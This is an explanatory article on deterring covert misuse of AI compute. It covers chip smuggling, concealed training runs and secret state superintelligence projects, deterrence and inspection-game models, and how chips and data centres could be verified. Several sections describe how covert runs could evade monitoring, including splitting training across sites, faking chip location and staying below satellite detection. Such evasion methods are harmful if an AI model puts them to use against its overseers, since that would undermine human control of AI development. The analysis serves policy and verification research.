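# Deterring covert misuse of AI compute through visible punishment

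## Covert compute misuse and the idea of deterrence

Covert compute misuse is the secret use of AI chips in a way that a law, an international agreement or a contract forbids. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A trader who ships chips to an embargoed buyer under false papers is committing covert misuse, and so would a government that secretly trained a powerful model after promising other governments not to. Deterrence is the attempt to prevent such acts by changing what would-be violators expect to happen if they commit them. Export controls on chips are already a legal form of deterrence. Deterrents against forbidden training so far exist mostly in proposals and in theory that strategists developed for nuclear weapons.

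### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The most widely used AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers built to render images and researchers began using around 2010–2012 to train neural networks. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with heavy power supply and cooling, and link them with fast connections so that they work as one machine. During a training run, the machine processes huge amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Running the finished model for users (inference) requires the same kind of chip, so finding a building full of AI chips does not prove that someone is carrying out a forbidden training run.

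The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, and a well-managed run might reach 40 per cent of that peak. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, and 1,000 would take the same time to complete a run of 10^24. Because owners hold many types of chip, analysts often convert a stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity.

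*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments focus on controlling chips rather than data or algorithms, on which AI also depends. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips, whereas anyone who obtains data, code or a trained model can copy it. Regulators can count chips and operations. A few firms dominate the main steps of chip production: design, fabrication, and the printing of very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. This concentration matters for punishment as well as prevention, because a state with influence over those firms can threaten to cut a violator off from future chips.

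Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses in the case. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a narrow model can be dangerous even if it took little compute to train. A compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule requires reporting, approval or abstention, therefore becomes less useful over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute in leading training runs has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models, while better algorithms allow developers to train dangerous ones below it.

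### Four kinds of covert violation

Smuggling is the most familiar kind of covert compute misuse. A government restricts the sale of chips to certain countries, and traders, shell companies or data centre operators evade the restriction. The state is then punishing private parties, who can lose money, businesses and sometimes their liberty, though many of them live outside its reach. It can be unclear what counts as an offence. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that for some years companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, yet it appeared that they could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

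In a second kind of violation, a developer trains a model above a legal or agreed compute threshold and conceals this, perhaps by under-reporting the total or spreading the run over several data centres. A regulator punishes a company under domestic law, but under a treaty the other parties would have to punish a state, including for what companies on its territory had done. Concealment need not be very elaborate at present. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them.

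The stakes are much higher when a state secretly tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with sole possession of such a system might be able to dominate all the others. No court has authority over a state that breaks the rules, so its rivals must punish it themselves, through sanctions, sabotage or force. They may also want to punish projects that no rule forbids. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. MAIM does not depend on the target having signed an agreement.

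Companies also break promises about compute. A cloud contract may forbid a customer to train certain models on rented chips, and a developer may pledge to a regulator or to its competitors that it will hold back a training run. A wronged contract partner can sue or cut off the service, but competitors who relied on a pledge can do little except complain in public or abandon their own restraint. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in November 2026 that it was postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller internal research. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training. A competitor that decided to match the delay would find it hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic was running permitted small experiments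 or the early weeks of a large run.

### What the law forbids in December 2026

Export controls are the rules with the clearest prohibitions. The US Commerce Department has tightened them repeatedly since October 2022, and its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends them to renting. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 scores a little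 under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. At the rate assumed above, that many chips would need about 38 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP and more than a year for 10^25.

Compute thresholds in force are much milder. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold doesn't limit the size of a run, so a covert violation would be a failure to report or to perform the other duties. In the United States a 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above a threshold, until another order revoked it in January 2025. The British government relies on voluntary testing.

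Limits on training are still only proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for American legislation. One would let authorities block the training of a model whose capabilities exceed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to a Greek report on the essay, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His argument for legislation bears directly on deterrence, because he thinks a single company dropping its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. On the same day, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*.

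The most detailed draft agreement for states comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. By the paper's figures, the upper limit is only about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

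Diplomacy between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, has not addressed covert compute misuse. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Under a recent executive order, American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge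 of military AI*). A financial news site also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*), but that phrase is too vague to forbid any particular training run.

No binding international limit on training runs appears to exist as of early December 2026. These accounts mention none, though no government has confirmed that there is none. President Trump's stated opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology makes an unannounced limit unlikely. A state that began a secret superintelligence project tomorrow would therefore break no treaty on training.

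### Punishment, denial, compellence and interruption

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty for it. In the new American export rule, for example, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider imposing import restrictions on them, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering their standing in the export control system.

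Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished it from deterrence by punishment around 1960, writing about nuclear and conventional forces, and the distinction applies easily to AI compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses one form of denial. Inspectors could limit the bandwidth between small groups of chips, for instance groups of 128, so that each group can still generate text for users but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. An operator who knows that the training run would be very slow has little reason to start it, whatever the penalty.

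Compellence uses a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling coined the term in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought compellence was harder than deterrence, partly because the other side must visibly give way and partly because the threat needs a deadline. The export rule also uses compellence. Data centres already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or face restrictions on future exports.

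Interruption stops a forbidden training run before the state benefits from it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention covert operations that degrade a run and, in the extreme case, physical attacks on data centres. They call the result deterrence, which is accurate as long as the threat alone keeps a state from starting. But interruption works more by denial than by punishment. A state whose run is sabotaged loses its investment and the advantage it hoped for, but if nothing further happens to it, it may consider the loss small and try again.

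Schelling added that a threat of punishment deters only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will go unpunished. If a man with a gun warns you not to take another step but seems likely to shoot even if you stand still, you may as well run. Governments often neglect this assurance. The Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in third countries has been illegal since 2023, although many firms had understood it to be legal, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about such past arrangements contestable. An operator that applies for a licence within the 90 days in effect discloses its past business to an agency that regards that business as a violation. Without some confidence that the agency will leave the past alone, the operator may prefer to keep quiet, which is the conduct the rule is meant to end.

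### From detection to belief

Punishment deters a covert violation only if several conditions hold. Someone must detect the violation and then attribute it to whoever is responsible. Attribution is a separate task when shell companies own the chips or when a government denies knowledge of a project on its soil. The party with the power to punish must use it, and the penalty must outweigh what the violator gains. The violator must also believe all this before acting, because a penalty that comes as a surprise can at best deter later violators.

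The probabilities of the early steps multiply, so moderate weakness at each step makes the whole threat weak. Suppose a smuggler sees a 70 per cent chance of being detected, a 70 per cent chance that investigators then identify him, and a 70 per cent chance that the government then acts. His overall chance of punishment, as he sees it, is about 34 per cent. If he keeps his profit either way and cares only about the average outcome, the penalty must be nearly three times the profit to deter him. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the probabilities for secret training runs. But the multiplication explains why a very large penalty can fail to deter, and why better detection can deter more than a longer sentence.

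Deterrence also depends on the violator's own estimates of the probabilities, which may be far from the truth. An intelligence agency with an excellent secret method for finding hidden data centres may catch a violator it did not deter, because he did not know the method existed. Published threats can also be misjudged. Officials in Malaysia, one of five countries that the November rule singles out for a high risk of chip diversion, can read the list of consequences for governments that tolerate evasion. But the Commerce Department has promised only to consider those consequences, so the officials will have to estimate for themselves how likely it is to impose them.

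## The violator's calculation

Whether a threat of punishment works depends on how a would-be violator compares the gain from a forbidden training run or chip sale with what they would lose if caught. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay on ordinary crime first published in 1968, gave economists their standard way to model this comparison. It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and money. On this account, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and explaining their behaviour requires no special psychology.

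### The basic condition

B is the gain, F the penalty and p the overall chance of punishment. The violator is assumed to be risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Some violators keep the gain even if they are punished, such as a developer that has finished a secret run and copied the model abroad. This developer expects B − pF, so the threat deters it only if pF is greater than B. Becker's equation describes this case. Other violators lose the gain if they are caught, such as a smuggler whose chips customs officers seize. The smuggler expects (1 − p)B − pF, so the threat deters him if pF is greater than (1 − p)B.

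Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a run above a legal compute threshold. It estimates a 0.6 chance that the regulator detects the run, a 0.7 chance that investigators then trace it to the company, and a 0.5 chance that the government then punishes the company. The overall chance of punishment is the product of these, p = 0.21. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed about $376 million (3.8 times the gain) if punishment also takes away the gain, or about $476 million (4.8 times the gain) if the developer keeps it.

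If the chances of attribution and of punishment rise to 0.9 each and detection stays at 0.6, the overall chance becomes 0.486. A penalty of about $106 million is then enough if the developer loses its gain, or about $206 million if it keeps it. In this invented example, better attribution and a firmer resolve to punish have the same effect as a penalty three and a half times as heavy, without any new method for finding hidden data centres.

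Detection can also help without attribution. Officials who discover an illegal cluster could cut its power before they know who owns it. With the original probabilities, the developer would then keep its gain only 40 per cent of the time and still face a 21 per cent chance of a penalty. A penalty of 1.9 times the gain would therefore deter it.

Becker concluded that when convicted offenders keep their gains, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine. Only the product of p and F matters to a risk-neutral offender in this case, and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, whereas catching people requires police and courts. This advice suits compute rules badly for two reasons. A company cannot pay more than it owns, which caps the fine. And where punishment removes the gain, deterrence requires p > B/(B + F). A 10 per cent rise in p then deters more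 than a 10 per cent rise in F, because each extra violator caught loses the gain as well as paying the penalty.

Whether a higher chance of punishment or a harsher penalty deters more also depends on the violator's attitude to risk. Becker showed that someone who likes risk responds more to an increase in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the penalty, while a cautious person responds more to the penalty. It is hard to know which description fits a government considering a secret AI project, and the people inside it may well differ.

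### When the inspector calculates too

Becker's violator treats p as fixed, like the chance of rain. But inspectors, unlike the weather, react to what violators do. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called ignoring this difference the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who acts as if he were alone on his island until he finds a footprint.

The inspection game is the simplest model that corrects the mistake. An agency decides whether to inspect a data centre, and the operator decides whether to break the rules, without either knowing the other's choice. The operator gains b = 10 if it breaks the rules without being inspected, loses f if an inspection catches it, and gets nothing if it complies. An inspection costs the agency c = 1 and prevents a harm of d = 20 if the operator is breaking the rules.

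No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agency always inspected, the operator would comply, and the agency would then want to save the cost of inspecting. Once it stopped, the operator would violate again. In equilibrium both sides therefore randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The operator is indifferent between violating and complying when the inspection rate is b/(b + f), which is the threshold from the basic condition in different notation. The agency is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the violation rate is c/d, because the expected harm from not inspecting then equals the cost of inspecting.

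With a penalty of 10, the agency inspects half the time and the operator violates 5 per cent of the time. If the legislature raises the penalty to 90, the agency inspects only 10 per cent of the time, which makes cheating as attractive as before, and the violation rate stays at 5 per cent. Undetected violations rise from 2.5 to about 4.5 in every 100 opportunities.

Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitors' incentives. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate. He thought the same reasoning explained why governments kept imposing economic sanctions on other countries while scholars found them ineffective.

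An agency can avoid this result by publicly committing to an inspection rate. If it announces a rate of 51 per cent and the operator believes it, the operator expects to do worse by violating, so it complies. With the heavier penalty, a rate of 11 per cent is enough.

| | Penalty 10 | Penalty 90 |
|---|---|---|
| **No commitment:** inspection rate | 50% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 5% | 5% |
| Agency's average loss | 1 | 1 |
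| **Public commitment:** inspection rate | 51% | 11% |
| Violation rate | 0 | 0 |
| Agency's average loss | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The heavier penalty benefits the agency only with commitment, in which case it saves most of the inspection budget and nobody cheats. Without commitment, the extra harm the agency suffers cancels out the money it saves on inspections.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this arrangement leadership and describes it as a natural fit for inspection problems. The gain can come entirely from the announcement. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. If the inspector publicly commits to the same random schedule he would have followed anyway, the other side stops mixing legal and illegal acts and complies for as long as any inspections remain. *Statistical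 Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the idea to inspections that sometimes raise false alarms, and finds that announcing the procedures in advance still leads to compliance under reasonable assumptions.

The agency can publish its inspection rate without helping anyone evade inspection, as long as it keeps the dates secret. Keeping to that rate is harder, because once every operator complies, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, and a finance ministry may press for cuts. A law or treaty that fixes the number of inspections would protect against this better than a statement of intent.

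Tsebelis did not accept that the order of moves matters, and cited sanctions as a case in which one side moves first and his result still holds. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. The sanctions example is also doubtful because a government that can see a violation, and would rather punish it than let it pass, has no reason to randomise, and a target that foresees this will comply. Tsebelis's argument requires conduct to be hidden, so that the inspector must decide whether to look before knowing whether there is anything to find. It is therefore more relevant to secret training runs than to most sanctions disputes.

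Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that, even when both sides move at once, the result holds only for all-or-nothing choices and small changes in the penalty. Developers have more than two options, since they can exceed a compute threshold by a little or a lot. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) models an agency that cannot commit itself and people who choose among several levels of compliance. In this model, small changes in fines don't affect behaviour, but large ones can. When both sides randomise, the fines determine which levels of violation people choose between, but not how often they choose each. If that carries over to AI, steeper penalties for very large runs might make covert runs smaller without making them rarer.

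In the published exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco objected that Tsebelis's game should be repeated rather than played once. The objection is fair for compute, because the same few agencies and developers will deal with each other for years and an agency can build a reputation for inspecting. A narrower version of Tsebelis's claim is still useful despite this criticism. A legislature that raises penalties without securing the inspection budget may get fewer inspections and the same amount of cheating.

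### Certainty against severity

Criminologists have spent decades testing whether offenders respond more to the probability of punishment or to its severity. Becker relied on early estimates for seven serious crimes in American states. Offences fell when either probability or severity rose, and usually fell more in response to probability. A 10 per cent increase in either one generally cut offences by less than 10 per cent.

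Later reviews strengthened the case for certainty. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that certain punishment deters, but little evidence that more severe punishment has a strong effect. Nagin later refined the claim in *Deterrence*, arguing that the deterrent is the certainty of apprehension, as distinct from the consequences of an arrest. Tyler (2025) also ranks likelihood first, followed by speed and then severity, and notes that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how frequently they break rules. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a bulletin from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The bulletin draws on an essay by Nagin, so it should not count as separate evidence.

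It is less clear why severity matters so little, and the reason affects where the finding applies. Becker's model implies that criminals enjoy risk, which may be true of burglars but isn't evidence about defence ministries. Tsebelis took the weak evidence on penalties as indirect support for his theory that enforcers relax when penalties rise. That could happen in any bureaucracy, including one that licenses chip exports. Severity may also matter little because many offenders lose what they took when they are caught. If so, the finding should hold for smugglers whose chips customs officers can seize.

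The criminological evidence seems a reasonable guide to what deters smugglers and company executives, because they are individuals who face courts, and an arrest harms them even before any sentence. Prosecutors and judges follow a routine once the police arrest a burglar, so apprehension carries most of the threat. But when intelligence agencies expose a state's secret project, other governments still have to decide whether to act, and they may decide not to. In the chain of probabilities above, certainty of apprehension covers detection and attribution but not the willingness to punish, which may be the least likely step when the violator is a state.

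The criminological findings also come mostly from comparing longer sentences with shorter ones, whereas a state considering a secret training run may expect either no penalty or one as severe as an attack on its data centres. Criminologists can observe thousands of offences, but there is no comparable record of governments caught in forbidden runs. The evidence supports spending on detection before raising penalties that are already serious, but it doesn't show that even certain detection would deter a government that knows it won't be punished.

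### Why late detection weakens punishment

A delayed penalty weighs less in the violator's calculation because people care less about distant consequences. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a penalty five years away counts for about 62 per cent as much as an immediate one. Officials who authorise a secret run may also expect to have left office by then.

Delay also weakens deterrence because a violator caught late may keep the gain. A regulator that discovers a run in its second week can stop it, but a year later the model is finished and copies may exist anywhere. In the worked example above, letting the violator keep the gain is alone enough to raise the necessary penalty from 3.8 to 4.8 times the gain.

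Between states, the forbidden activity may also make the violator strong enough to resist punishment. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development when the follower is six months behind the leader. Either could secretly continue. The only punishment in the model is that if monitors catch one country in time, the other resumes development and the two compete again.

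Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances undetected and 1.0 if the race resumes. Cheating thus offers a gain of 0.7 and risks a loss of 1.5. By the basic condition, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent, to deter cheating. This figure is encouragingly low, but at that rate cheating is only no better than complying on average, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

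The 32 per cent also has to fall within the response window, which is the time the cheater needs to catch up with the paused leader. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model compute doubles every six months. After a year of compliance the follower would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The window shrinks without any visible change, because neither country's best model improves during the pause.

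A fixed standard of inspection therefore becomes less adequate as the pause goes on. Monitoring that detects cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start, but if a violation began a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before the alarm was raised. To keep the same 32 per cent chance of detecting a violation in the shrinking time available, monitors must roughly double their detection rate over two years, from 0.032 to 0.067 a month. The countries pay for this monitoring, and eventually it costs them more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. It happens after 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to restart its own programme after an alarm, and after 10.9 months if it needs two.

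Gan assumed the payoffs and monitoring costs rather than estimating them, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date to plan a treaty around. The mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers, though. If chips accumulate during a pause, detection has to become faster every year to deter violations as well as before.

### When the prize looks decisive

The basic condition also implies that, unless punishment is certain, a large enough gain will outweigh any finite penalty. If the heaviest penalty other states could impose is 100 units, and a violator that is caught also loses its gain, then a 48.6 per cent chance of punishment deters only gains below about 95 units. A 90 per cent chance deters gains up to 900 units, and a 99 per cent chance deters gains up to 9,900.

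This matters little for most violations, because smugglers earn profits that courts can match with penalties. Superintelligence is different if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a state with sole possession of it might dominate all the others. A government that believed this would consider tariffs and sanctions small compared with what it could gain. It might also expect to escape them, since a state that dominates its rivals need not accept their penalties. Its rivals could then punish only failed attempts. A government that suspects its rival is already cheating has a further reason to cheat, which is to avoid defeat.

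In the extreme case of Gan's model, two countries are equally advanced and merely passing the other is decisive. A secret advance then succeeds at once, leaving no time to respond, so no finite amount of monitoring can deter it. The outlook improves if a cheater needs a longer lead before it can do anything decisive. At Gan's baseline costs, an agreement cannot begin if the required lead is six months, but it can last until month 12.4 if the required lead is 12 months.

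The decision to cheat therefore depends heavily on how valuable a temporary lead is, which is uncertain. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader but does not reach the most advanced level of AI first, because the leader's research is much faster once it restarts. Cheating is decisive in that scenario only if the follower can use its lead before the leader passes it again. But a government that believes a short lead is decisive is equally hard to deter whether or not it is right.

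A secret run improves a state's chances of winning but does not guarantee victory, so treating the prize as infinite would go too far. The gain from cheating is the value of winning multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into AI chips, therefore looks for the agreement that gives the first defector the smallest such increase. If winning is worth 1,000 units and the penalty and the 48.6 per cent chance of punishment stay as above, the threat works as long as cheating raises the chance of victory by less than about 9.5 percentage points. Hardware that makes a large covert run very slow provides deterrence by denial, because it reduces how much a single violation contributes towards superintelligence without changing the value of superintelligence itself.

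Making compliance more attractive also reduces the net gain from a violation. The same paper points out that a defector has more to lose by breaking an agreement that greatly lowers the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, if both countries verifiably do the same safety research during the pause, the payoff from complying rises only from 2.5 to 2.6, but the agreement remains worthwhile until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

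When neither penalties nor denial is enough, rivals can still interrupt a secret run. The threat of interruption has the same weakness as the threat of punishment, since a 10 per cent chance of a prize worth 1,000 is worth 100, which may well exceed the cost of trying. But interruption works even on a violator it has failed to deter. Rivals who can stop nine out of ten secret runs before they yield anything will prevent most of the harm, however much the violator wanted the prize. They have to be able to do it repeatedly, because a state that can afford three independent attempts at those odds has a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, unless each interruption also deprives it of the chips it would need for the next.

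## Detecting a violation and proving who did it

Nobody can punish or interrupt a secret training run without first detecting it. No international limit on training runs exists, so there is no enforcement record to study. The evidence on detection consists of engineering assessments, some figures on chips that analysts have already located, and a model of deterrence designed for cyberattacks.

### Watching chips, buildings and people

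States can check on one another without permission by using satellite images, trade and power data, and spies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect these methods to show the broad outline of another state's activity, such as how much it invests in chips and electricity, but not to show reliably what its data centres compute. To find that out reliably, a state needs the other to admit inspectors or accept measuring devices that both sides trust.

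Supply-chain records are probably the best way to learn where chips are. Fewer than 20 factories fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip there and follow it to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart think this would work better than searching for secret data centres, because a missing chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment and because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Existing chips are a bigger problem, because companies already own millions of them and Scher and Thiergart know of no central register.

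Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately. They would count a sample of the chips and leave cameras to show whether anyone removes chips later. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive. Such a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips secure enough to resist a well-funded state are at least two years away.

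Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to establish what the chips are computing. A data centre could keep a register of its computations, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check its accuracy. Security features inside the chips could help confirm the register, but Harack and colleagues see serious obstacles to adding new ones. Chip-makers might have to cooperate, and the new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the stock. Nobody can examine an entire finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival could not rule out hidden functions. Devices outside the chip, such as taps on network cables, are simpler to build and easier for both sides to examine. Harack and colleagues think engineers might deploy them after as little as several months of focused work.

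People who work on a secret project can expose things that instruments miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three largely independent layers of verification, alongside on-chip features, network taps and power sensors. States could set up whistleblower programmes soonest because these programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A whistleblower can also name the person who gave the order, which a satellite image cannot show. Intelligence agencies may have equally specific evidence, but using it in public could expose their sources.

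Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their conclusion is more convincing because they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. However, verification would depend on infrastructure that nobody has built, including a neutral data centre, secured by both sides, where software would check each side's records without showing them to the other. A violator will also look for the least guarded route, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check, as Baker and colleagues point out.

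### Hidden capacity

The search for undeclared chips is likely to be the weakest check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three sub-problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

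As a crude fallback, authorities could cut the power to any known data centre whose activity they cannot verify, and halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Neither measure affects a site that nobody has found. But if authorities controlled all new chips, the hidden stock would stop growing, and they would only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

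Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has tried to locate chips from public sources. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm publicly, so the chips it did not locate are not necessarily hidden. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to specific owners, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Some of those may have been smuggled.

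Analysts can reliably use satellite images to find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites that large need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building, while smaller ones look like ordinary commercial premises. The 10 MW figure comes from a single public test, in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

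Deliberate concealment makes data centres harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and suggest that searching may work for data centres with more than about 50,000 chips.

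### The time available

Whether a hidden site matters depends on how quickly it could complete a forbidden run. As before, the table assumes 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
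| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four set strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Satellites would be quite useful for enforcing the highest limit, because a site just too small for them to notice would need almost eight years to reach it. Ten such sites training one model together could reach it in about 290 days if they lost no efficiency and inspectors missed all ten. A site with 1,000 chips, far fewer than satellites can reliably detect, could exceed the lowest limit in a month.

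The lowest limit also leaves little time to act against a site that is large enough to see. With 10,000 chips, the run takes three days, and governments would have to notice it, agree on what it was and intervene before it ended. They would have much longer to find the building and the chips, so in practice they would have to act while the run was still being prepared. MAIM has a similar difficulty because rivals can sabotage a bid for dominance only if they see it in time.

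Occasional visits to declared sites would miss most short runs. If inspectors arrive unannounced once every 30 days and see only what is running at that moment, they have about a 10 per cent chance of catching a three-day run and a 96 per cent chance of catching one that lasts 29 days. Records of past activity let inspectors discover a run weeks later, when it is too late to stop the run but still possible to punish it.

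Records work less well at very large sites. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, which is nearly 10 per cent of a month's capacity at a site with 10,000 chips but only 1 per cent at a site with 100,000. If inspectors can account for a site's activity to within 5 per cent, they will notice the missing time at the smaller site but not at the larger one. Baker and colleagues warn that inspection methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise, and they limit their own proposals to activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. A low limit may therefore be hardest to enforce at the largest sites, even though inspectors can find those sites most easily.

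### False alarms

Even if a test is usually right, most of the sites it flags can be innocent. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites, and 2 per cent of them cheat. If a test flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest sites, it will flag 18 of the 20 cheats and 49 of the 980 honest sites, so only 27 per cent of the flagged sites will be guilty. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever violations are rare.

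A government that punished every flagged site would punish almost three innocent operators for each guilty one. This would be unjust and would weaken deterrence. An honest operator would face a 5 per cent chance of punishment, so cheating would raise the risk by only 85 percentage points rather than 90.

A second test of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Of the sites that both tests flag, 87 per cent are guilty, although requiring both flags catches only 81 per cent of the cheats instead of 90. Two tests that both measure power use would be less helpful, because an honest site with unusual consumption could set off both. It is better to confirm a power reading with a whistleblower's account or a rerun of declared work.

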